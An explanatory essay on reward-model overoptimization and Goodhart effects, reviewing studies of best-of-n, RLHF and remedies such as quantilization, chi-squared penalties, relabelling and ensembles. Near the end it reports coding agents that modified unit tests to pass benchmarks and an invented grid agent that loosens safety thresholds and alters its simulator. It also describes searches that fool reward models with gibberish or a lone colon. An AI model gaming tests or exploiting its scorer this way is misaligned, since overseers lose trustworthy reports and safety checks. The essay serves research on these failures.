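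Tests of real reward models give direct evidence of dependence, at least on programming tasks. Gui and colleagues evaluated 13 reward models on five sets of problems with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. On the coding set, best-of-n with three of the models did worse than random selection, by 17, 17 and 8 percentage points at n = 32. Independent noise can't make selection worse than random. A fourth model peaked at n = 2 and had lost 6 points by n = 32. On the other four sets, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following, the top-ranked eighth of responses was better than average for every reward model. These tests reach only 2.5 nats, so they don't rule out declines under stronger optimization.

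The same two bell curves generate every row of the table above, with no change at a score of 5, so someone who measured both spreads on a few hundred ordinary answers of each kind could have predicted the fall. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this dependence is closer to model insufficiency than to a change in regime. Gao and colleagues' expectation may therefore be right under the broad definition of extremal Goodhart, but the decline they measured doesn't establish that the reward model entered a region where its earlier behavior was no guide.

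### What more preference data buys

The largest recent study of preference data suggests an even simpler explanation, but only for the rise in true reward. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired them to give 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by changing how many prompts they included. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

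This peak gain grew roughly linearly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted significantly better than log M. Log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy when random label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. The pattern also held when an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n.

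If the peak gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which every possible response has an independent gold reward from one normal distribution. They proved that the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit comes from a familiar property of normal variables: the highest of N independent draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others, so the best possible strategy is to pick the best response among those that appeared in a comparison. The model has no extreme region where the rules change.

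It explains why the peak grows slowly and why gold reward first rises with the square root of KL divergence, but not why gold reward later falls. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the upper limit is flat. The ideal proxy in the proof gives every unfamiliar response an average score, so optimizing it harder doesn't change the gain. Explaining the fall requires a further assumption about the proxy's errors. For example, if the proxy overrated some unfamiliar responses at random, strong optimization would select those, and the average gold reward would fall back toward that of the base policy. Missing data would cause this failure, even though the gold rewards followed the same distribution everywhere.

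The model also simplifies how reward models learn. It assumes that each response's reward is unrelated to any other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. In the experiments, all the test responses were new, and the proxies could score them only by generalizing. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for the proxies' ability to generalize. The fit to the peak therefore supports their formula more strongly than the assumption of independent rewards behind it.

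### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing methods could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would start with a pool like the one Aouad and colleagues built, in which a gold model and a proxy have both scored thousands of responses per prompt. They would choose a proxy whose best-of-n curve clearly declines. For each prompt, they would then fit a line that predicts the proxy score from the gold score and treat the residuals as the error.

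They could then shuffle the errors among the responses to the same prompt, add them back to the predicted scores, and repeat the best-of-n search. Shuffling keeps every outlier but breaks the link between error and quality. If the gold reward still falls, heavy-tailed noise is enough to explain it. If the gold reward no longer falls, the error must depend on quality.

In that case, the next step would be to estimate how the error varies with the gold score using only the lowest-ranked 99% of responses, then use that estimate to forecast the gold score in the top 1%. If the forecast were accurate, the decline would follow from a relationship already present among ordinary responses. If the gold score fell much more steeply than forecast, that would be evidence of extremal Goodhart in the stricter sense, in which the relationship changes near the top.

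An experiment could test whether scarce data causes such a change. Researchers would train two new proxies on equal numbers of comparisons, one using random pairs and the other taking half its pairs from responses that the original proxy ranked in the top 1%. If the original proxy failed because it had seen too few such responses, the gold reward should peak much later with the targeted pairs than with the random pairs. If poor responses are hard to score even with plenty of examples, the two peaks should be close together. For reinforcement learning, the targeted pairs would have to come from the optimized policy.

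## What lies at the maximum of an imperfect objective?

Edge instantiation is a claim about the proxy's maximum, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from searches that stop well short of it. Theorists have worked out what the maximum looks like in simple models, and experimenters have searched directly for the inputs that particular reward models score highest.

### Proxies that omit something people value

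In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled an agent whose objective leaves out some of what people want, and proved a version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. A state of the world, s, consists of several attributes, and people want more of each. The agent's proxy increases with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

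If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the original state wasn't the maximum. Russell wrote that this happens "often", but in this model it always happens, because every omitted attribute uses resources that could raise the proxy.

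The final state is therefore extreme, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may not even be suboptimal. (In Neth's budget example, the lopsided outcome was also the best one.) Two further conditions guarantee harm:

- For every utility level u, the possible states with a true utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
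- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Under these conditions, complete optimization brings true utility down to u or lower, for any value of u. This holds for every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it covers, and for every optimization algorithm. Without compactness, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

Their own example is a content recommender with four attributes, but two are enough to show the effect. Let A be ad revenue and B community well-being, with a shared budget of A + B ≤ 4 and a true utility of

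U = −2^(−A) − 2^(−B)

Each extra unit of revenue is worth half as much as the one before, and each lost unit of well-being hurts twice as much as the one before. The proxy is A alone.

| Ad revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 8 | −4 | −16 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,024 |

If well-being can't fall below 0, maximizing revenue ends at A = 4, which is exactly as good as the starting point. If the floor is −10, it ends at −1,024, and lowering the floor further can make the loss arbitrarily large. The size of the loss therefore depends on how bad the things the proxy ignores can get.

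Changing the true utility to A + B removes the problem. Every state that uses the whole budget then has utility 4, so trading well-being for revenue doesn't lower utility, however low the floor is. Compactness fails here because the states with utility 4 extend forever in both directions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition whose main part is diminishing returns, meaning that the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows.

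The table also shows a rise and fall like the one in the overoptimization experiments, but without measurement noise or a learned proxy, and with one formula applying throughout. Someone who saw only the first two rows would think revenue was an excellent guide.

For a reward model, the assumption of complete omission is the doubtful one. A model trained on thousands of comparisons has probably learned something about most of what people care about, though it may weigh some of it badly. Suppose the proxy in the example gave well-being 1% of its proper weight:

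−2^(−A) − 0.01 × 2^(−B)

The proxy's maximum is at A = 5.3 and B = −1.3, where the true utility is about −2.5. That is worse than the starting point, but it would be the same even if the floor were at minus a million. In this example, the search stops even though well-being is badly underweighted, because the proxy becomes more sensitive to well-being as well-being gets worse. A learned proxy would need the same shape in situations far worse than any in its training data, and training does not guarantee that.

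### Why an optimizer ends up in a corner

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explained the rise and fall geometrically, without assuming that the objective omits any features. They considered decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, and described each policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-faced solid that can have any number of dimensions. The corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

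A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list, so raising the reward means moving through the solid in a fixed direction. The proxy and the true reward each have such a direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's direction will at first raise the true reward too. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

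For example, suppose the optimizer is confined to a quadrilateral with corners at (−1, 2), (1, 2), (3, −2) and (−1, −2), and starts at (0, 0). The proxy is x and the true goal is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. The optimizer moves right until it reaches the slanted side at (2, 0), which raises the goal from 0 to 2. To increase x further, it must move down that side to the corner at (3, −2), which raises the proxy from 2 to 3 but lowers the goal from 2 to 1. The goal is highest at the other end of that side, (1, 2), where it equals 3.

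Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls as the path runs into one face after another. The path keeps turning away from its initial direction, so a conflict with the true reward becomes more likely as optimization pressure increases.

They then measured how common the effect is in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, random networks of states, and trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and built ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

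In the polytope, "the maximum lies at an edge" is true almost by definition, which makes it much less worrying. The true reward also reaches its maximum at a corner, and a corner can be an ordinary policy, such as always turning left on one square of a grid and right on another. Whether the corner an optimizer reaches is bad depends on how far apart the directions of the proxy and true rewards are.

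The 19.3% figure isn't a good estimate for real systems. It could be too high, because the rewards were random, whereas designers choose proxies because they seem to work. But the environments were also tiny, and Yudkowsky expects trouble where there are too many options for anyone to survey, so the figure could also be too low.

### Catastrophe from missing information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information.

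In the paper's model, the designer has a true reward r* that assigns each possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward r̂, which the designer fixes in advance. The agent knows its environment, including which policies lead to which outcomes, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title.

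They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, comes from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's. If a superintelligent robot pursued a random function of its camera images, it would probably rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

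They have in mind situations where V̄ and the standard deviation σ̄ of the true reward that this agent obtains are both close to zero, and V₀ is far above both. The designer sets a safety threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and an average true reward below V† counts as catastrophic. If the threshold is in the middle of the gap, a catastrophe is a result much worse than doing nothing useful, but if it is just below V₀, a modest loss also qualifies.

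Their main theorem gives the information that any proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. The KL term is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. The term p measures how attainable the most attainable outcome is.

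The KL term grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome from among all the others. Let V† be 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 be one in a million. The divergence is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 9 bits

That is very little, but naming a single safe outcome isn't enough, because the designer doesn't know in advance what will be possible. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. If every outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs something like a ranked list of a billion safe outcomes, so that the agent can go down the list until it finds one it can achieve. The factor 1/p is then a billion, and the bound is nine billion bits.

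Comparing two given responses gives at most one bit, so this would require at least nine billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000. But nine billion bits is only a little over a gigabyte, so whether the bound is impractical depends heavily on the numbers.

For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes to specify one outcome, and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure seems too high. Describing one outcome in every detail could take that much, but the designer only has to single out some safe outcome. If one in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were so rare that singling one out meant specifying nearly everything about it.

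### A disaster with no pull toward an edge

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that people dislike a flooded workshop would therefore reveal nothing about whether they would dislike a flooded kitchen, and no reward model could generalize. The disaster occurs entirely because the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest is in effect a random one, unless the designer happened to send information about it, and nearly all outcomes are close to worthless.

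This mechanism doesn't push the agent toward an edge, because the outcomes have no sizes or quantities that would make one more extreme than another. Two designers with slightly different gaps in their information could get two unrelated disasters, whereas edge instantiation predicts that repeated searches will move in the directions the objective neglects. The theorem supports the claim that the maximum of an imperfect objective is bad, but it gives no reason to expect tiny smiling faces rather than some other worthless arrangement of matter. By contrast, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts the exact direction if we know which attributes the proxy omits.

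Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that a group may be no more attainable than a single outcome, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

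This is true if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If they vary independently, a group of a thousand outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an attainable one, and the bound shrinks a thousandfold. The bound would shrink even more, to about nine bits, if a single group were nearly always attainable, because the factor 1/p would then be close to 1. The outcomes that leave the world roughly as it is might be such a group. Whether a designer can describe that group briefly is also the question in the dispute over asking for ten paperclips "without disturbing the world".

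### Limited pressure can help where full maximization ruins

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose the mixture P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here λ is the optimization pressure. This is the penalized objective of RLHF with λ = 1/β, applied to whole policies instead of responses. They prove that, for any allowance of information, however small, some proxy within that allowance raises the average true reward above V₀ at some positive λ. The only condition is that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

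The proof uses a very faint proxy, equal to η times the true reward plus independent normal noise, with η close to zero. At λ = 0, the average true reward rises with λ at a rate of

η × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

The noise averages to zero, so even a weak signal makes the rate positive. The agent also stays close to policies that are harmless anyway.

Under the earlier theorem's conditions, fully maximizing the same faint proxy over all policies would lead to catastrophe. This is consistent with the result that independent noise can't make best-of-n worse than a random draw, because that result assumes a separate error for each draw. With a fixed proxy, the error depends on the outcome, so all draws that lead to the same outcome share the same error.

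Suppose that 99% of an untrained robot's policies end with it lying harmlessly on the floor, and the other 1% lead to a million different bad outcomes. Suppose also that the proxy is pure noise, so it gives each outcome an independent random score. The harmless outcome gets only one score, however often it is drawn, while each bad outcome gets its own. If a search draws 10 policies and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks the harmless outcome about 95% of the time. With 100 draws this falls to 63%, and with 10,000 to 1%. A search over all the outcomes picks it about once in a million.

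So weak selection keeps most of the starting point's safety, while maximization loses it. But Goldilocks' Law only proves that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimization pressure exist. It doesn't show that a particular designer's proxy has a useful level of pressure or how to find it, and if the signal is very faint, the gain could be negligible. It also doesn't show whether true reward declines slowly or collapses after its peak.

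### Searching reward models for their highest scores

A reward model is a computable function, so researchers can search for its maximum without training a language model on it. For very short responses, they can check every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nearly all were in the top twenty of a public leaderboard. Those built on Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

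The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE" and also ranked "felicity" and "wonder" near the top. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The oddest top answer was "sonder", a word a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.

Christian and colleagues also had the models rank several thousand people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared with one another. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The visitors' favorite was "Universe", whose average rank among the models was 320.

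These are true maxima, and most of them are reasonable answers. This counts against the idea that the maximum of a learned objective is always bizarre, although a one-word response has few ways to go wrong. The larger vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token combinations, too many to check. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a string and swaps tokens one at a time, guided by the gradient of the reward. It can miss the true maximum, so its results give only a lower bound on the highest reward.

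With two or three tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model gave more than 9 points to "LIFE" and "LOVE" surrounded by the asterisks that mark bold type, twice the score of the best single token. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever without requiring a one-word answer, the search returned "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, one search produced a string ending in "This famous response WINS!"

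These ungrammatical strings are full of bold type, warm language and self-praise, all of which may accompany good answers in ordinary data. The searches all used the same reward model, and the results became less sensible as the search space grew. Both observations fit edge instantiation, but they come from a handful of searches on one small model.

### From garbled answers to gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched a far larger space. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, to raise a reward model's score. The language model wrote a response of up to 2,048 tokens, a fixed rule replaced its tokens with others, and the reward model scored the scrambled text. One version of the rule decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. This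 scrambling let the search explore text that a language model would hardly ever write.

The target reward model had 8 billion parameters and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. The researchers compared the scrambled responses with GPT-5's answers on 100 prompts, using eight responses per prompt.

| Responses | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
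| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimized, with another model's token numbers | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimized, with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

The winning texts were unintelligible strings of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages. Under the standard preference formula, a 26-point lead implies odds of over 100 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

The random tokens didn't score well, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the high scores, and the search must have found particular patterns. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't optimize readable text equally hard, so a readable response with an even higher score may exist. It would have to score about two and a half times as high as GPT-5's average answer.

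This is the best evidence that a learned objective can give its highest scores to outputs nobody intended, but it is weaker evidence that optimization pushes in a predictable direction. A designer who knew everything the reward model leaves out could predict that faces would shrink or that well-being would fall, but probably not which multilingual fragments would score highest. In that respect, the gibberish looks more like the arbitrary errors in Marklund and colleagues' model.

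The adversarial string that Kwa and colleagues found is so far from ordinary text that no sampler would ever reach it, but high-scoring regions needn't be isolated points. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the high-reward region around 100 optimized tokens was 2.2 times as large as the region around random ones. A 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly larger region, but the tokens that raised its scores on one set of math problems did not raise them on another.

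Some degenerate answers are also very short. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that check whether an answer is correct, and found that GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time. A policy can produce a colon without moving thousands of nats from where it started. Under a pass/fail judge, an accepted colon scores the same as a correct answer, much as the flooded workshop scores the same as the four sensible buckets.

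### Bad answers that ordinary optimization seldom finds

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared a deliberate search for bad high-scoring responses with ordinary overoptimization. Their attacker was a language model that gained reward for a high score from the target reward model and lost about ten times as much for a high score from another reward model. It also got a large penalty if the target's score fell below the average for ordinary responses. The attacker therefore looked for responses that the target scored well and the other model scored very low. To produce ordinary overoptimization, they trained a second policy on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

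In a setup with a gold reward model, a response counted as a strict success if the target reward model scored it above the ordinary average and the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations below. On test prompts, the attacker succeeded 100% of the time and the overoptimized policy 1.3% of the time.

They repeated the comparison on three leading reward models, with four people judging the responses. Here a pair of responses counted as a success if the target scored one higher but the people preferred the other.

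| Target reward model | Deliberate attack | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models, which again suggests errors specific to each model more than a shared direction. The overoptimized policy, by contrast, often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

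These attacks didn't search for the maximum, because once a response passed the threshold, the attacker gained much more by lowering the other reward model's score than by raising the target's. The results therefore show that a search for terrible responses with above-average scores can easily find them, but not that the highest-scoring response is terrible. They also show how misleading an ordinary training run can be about which other responses a reward model would score above average.

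### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

Developers often score coding agents by whether a program passes its tests, and some agents have found unintended ways to pass. Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents that modified unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's parts, to improve their benchmark results. The reports come from *ImpossibleBench* (2026) by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, a benchmark of how readily language models exploit test cases. Such a solution usually isn't extreme, and a person in a hurry might think of it too. Editing a test earns the same full marks as fixing the program, and once the program passes, further edits can't raise the score. Marklund and colleagues also give an invented example that is closer to edge instantiation. A coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages, most of which are protective shutdowns that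 occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. Each loosening removes more shutdowns and raises the score again, so the agent has a reason to continue until the grid has no protection left.

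## Do the same remedies work against all three?

If edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and overoptimization are the same phenomenon, a remedy for one should work on the others, so a remedy that works on one and fails on another suggests different causes. A remedy that works on all three is weaker evidence of a shared cause. All three problems get worse as the search gets stronger, so weakening the search will help with all of them, whatever the cause. Remedies that improve the proxy are more informative, because they have to fix whatever is wrong with it.

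### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant recommends two remedies for extremal Goodhart: quantilization and regularization, which penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. Quantilization starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a proxy maximizer over the actions the base distribution could produce.

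A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses to derive its guarantees. Let D(a) be an action's base probability, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never below zero. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

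For q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the base distribution's. Suppose people asked to fill a cauldron flood the workshop one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that starts from their behavior floods it at most one time in 10,000, even if flooding has the highest proxy value and a maximizer would therefore do it every time. In the circle example, the top 1% of draws have an average goal value of about 2.1, compared with 0 for the maximizer and 2.7 for the best average at any proxy value.

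The bound doesn't depend on why the proxy fails, so it covers extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation equally well. Best-of-n has a similar bound, since a response is at most 100 times as likely to appear among 100 draws as on a single draw. The searches behind the best-of-n overoptimization curves therefore already have this protection, and the gold reward still falls. Quantilization guards against rare catastrophes much better than against the ordinary wrong answers that a reward model scores highly. A hundredfold limit is valuable if the base policy causes a disaster once in a million tries, but if its answers are wrong 30% of the time, the limit allows them to be wrong every time.

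It also protects less as the task gets harder. If only one human plan in a billion would work, the agent needs a q of about one in a billion to find it, and the bound then allows the one-in-a-million flood to become a certainty. MIRI says the method also depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and does badly in repeated games. A 0.01-quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence of ten up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as under the base distribution.

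The guarantee also depends on harm never being negative. Suppose the proxy overrates the top 1% of actions by 1,000 points and underrates all the others by about 10. These errors cancel over the whole base distribution, so the proxy looks accurate on average, but every action the quantilizer chooses is worth 1,000 points less than its proxy score. Carey proves that if there is no limit on how far the proxy can underrate actions, quantilization has no guarantee.

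Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the fully optimized agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimized agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

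### A KL penalty works like early stopping

For reward models, the usual way to limit the search is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved from the base policy. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. This is why their main runs had no penalty, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

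The ideal solution to the penalized problem suggests why the peak didn't improve. The ranking of the responses is the same at every β, so a response that the reward model overrates is still overrated. (With heavy-tailed error, the penalty may not even hold the proxy reward down.)

Stopping early also requires knowing when to stop. Researchers running an experiment with a gold model can see when its score peaks, but a developer without one has to pay people to judge the responses as training goes on.

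### A penalty that is harsher on rare responses

Some recent methods replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the new policy's responses, while the χ² divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write as C:

χ² divergence = (C − 1)/2

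The average ratio limits how much the reward model's errors can mislead the policy. If the root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is ε, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C × ε. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is 1 point. (A 0.01-quantilizer has C = 100.)

A rare, misjudged response shows the difference between the two penalties. Suppose the base policy gives it once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. With β = 1, a KL penalty lets its probability grow by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, and it ends up as 69% of the policy's output. The χ² solution is

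π = π₀ × (r − λ)/β, or zero where r is below λ

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight now rises in a straight line instead of exponentially, so the misjudged response grows only about elevenfold, to 0.1% of the output. A χ² penalty would have to be about 700 times weaker to let it reach 69%. But it holds back a rare response just as firmly when the response really is 10 points better.

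Huang and colleagues call this pessimism, because the method gives a high score less weight when the base policy rarely gives the response. Their algorithm needs no training. It draws N responses, uses the scores to calculate the cutoff, and then accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. They proved that ordinary best-of-n can get steadily worse as N grows, while the performance guarantee for their method doesn't weaken. They also proved a limit on what any algorithm can achieve, which depends on the reward model's error and on how often the base policy gives good responses, so no method of this kind can make up for a base policy that rarely gives them.

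Huang and colleagues had a small language model answer grade-school math problems and used four reward models to select among up to 8,192 answers to each. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, both methods raised accuracy by about the same amount, 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for pessimistic selection. The comparison somewhat favored pessimism, because they reported its best setting of β but didn't tune N for best-of-n.

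Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, applied a χ² penalty to agents that act over many steps. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, which is close to the starting point of extremal Goodhart. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. They proved that a sufficiently penalized policy is guaranteed to improve the true reward by a minimum amount, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

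Their penalty applies to how often the agent reaches each state as well as to the actions it takes there, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. They tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and RLHF. In every setting it gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions alone, and χ² often did better than KL. The same remedy therefore helped with both hand-written objectives and learned reward models. Since it works by keeping agents close to the base policy's behavior, this shows only that both problems depend on distance from that policy.

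### Repeated labelling

Those methods leave the proxy as it is and limit the search. Developers can also improve the proxy by collecting new comparisons on the optimized policy's own responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, with a freshly trained reward model each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains

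(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

and the k rounds together gain

d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. Splitting the same distance into k = 4 rounds adds 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4, or 1.88, so the total gain is 3.24.

The formula implies that four rounds multiply both the peak gain and the distance of the peak by four, and a hundred rounds by a hundred. But each round restarts on the steep first part of the curve, where the formula is unreliable, and Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. They also point out that relabelling leaves the effect of *a* unchanged, including whatever part of it is regressional Goodhart.

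*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller reward models. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences. But the improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version of the experiment. The formula's assumption of a constant gain per round therefore looks too optimistic.

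Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data. Using only the newest labels also helped a great deal, even though the amount of data was the same as in the first round. This suggests that the first reward model failed partly because its training data didn't include the kinds of responses an optimized policy writes, as the extremal Goodhart explanation predicts.

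The best results also came from restarting from the base policy each round. When each round continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. New labels improved the reward model but didn't reliably fix a policy that had already learned to exploit the earlier version.

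Relabelling works for text because a bad response does little damage. The policy writes it, a person rates it poorly, and the next reward model gives it a lower score. Relabelling is much less useful against the kind of edge instantiation that Yudkowsky fears, such as an agent turning the world's matter into tiny smiling faces, because no one would survive to label the result.

### Ensembles of reward models

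An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared averaging the five scores with two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

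With either cautious rule, they saw no overoptimization in best-of-n up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats. They still saw overoptimization with the plain average when they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse. Here the KL penalty did more than stop training early, because it was combined with a better proxy.

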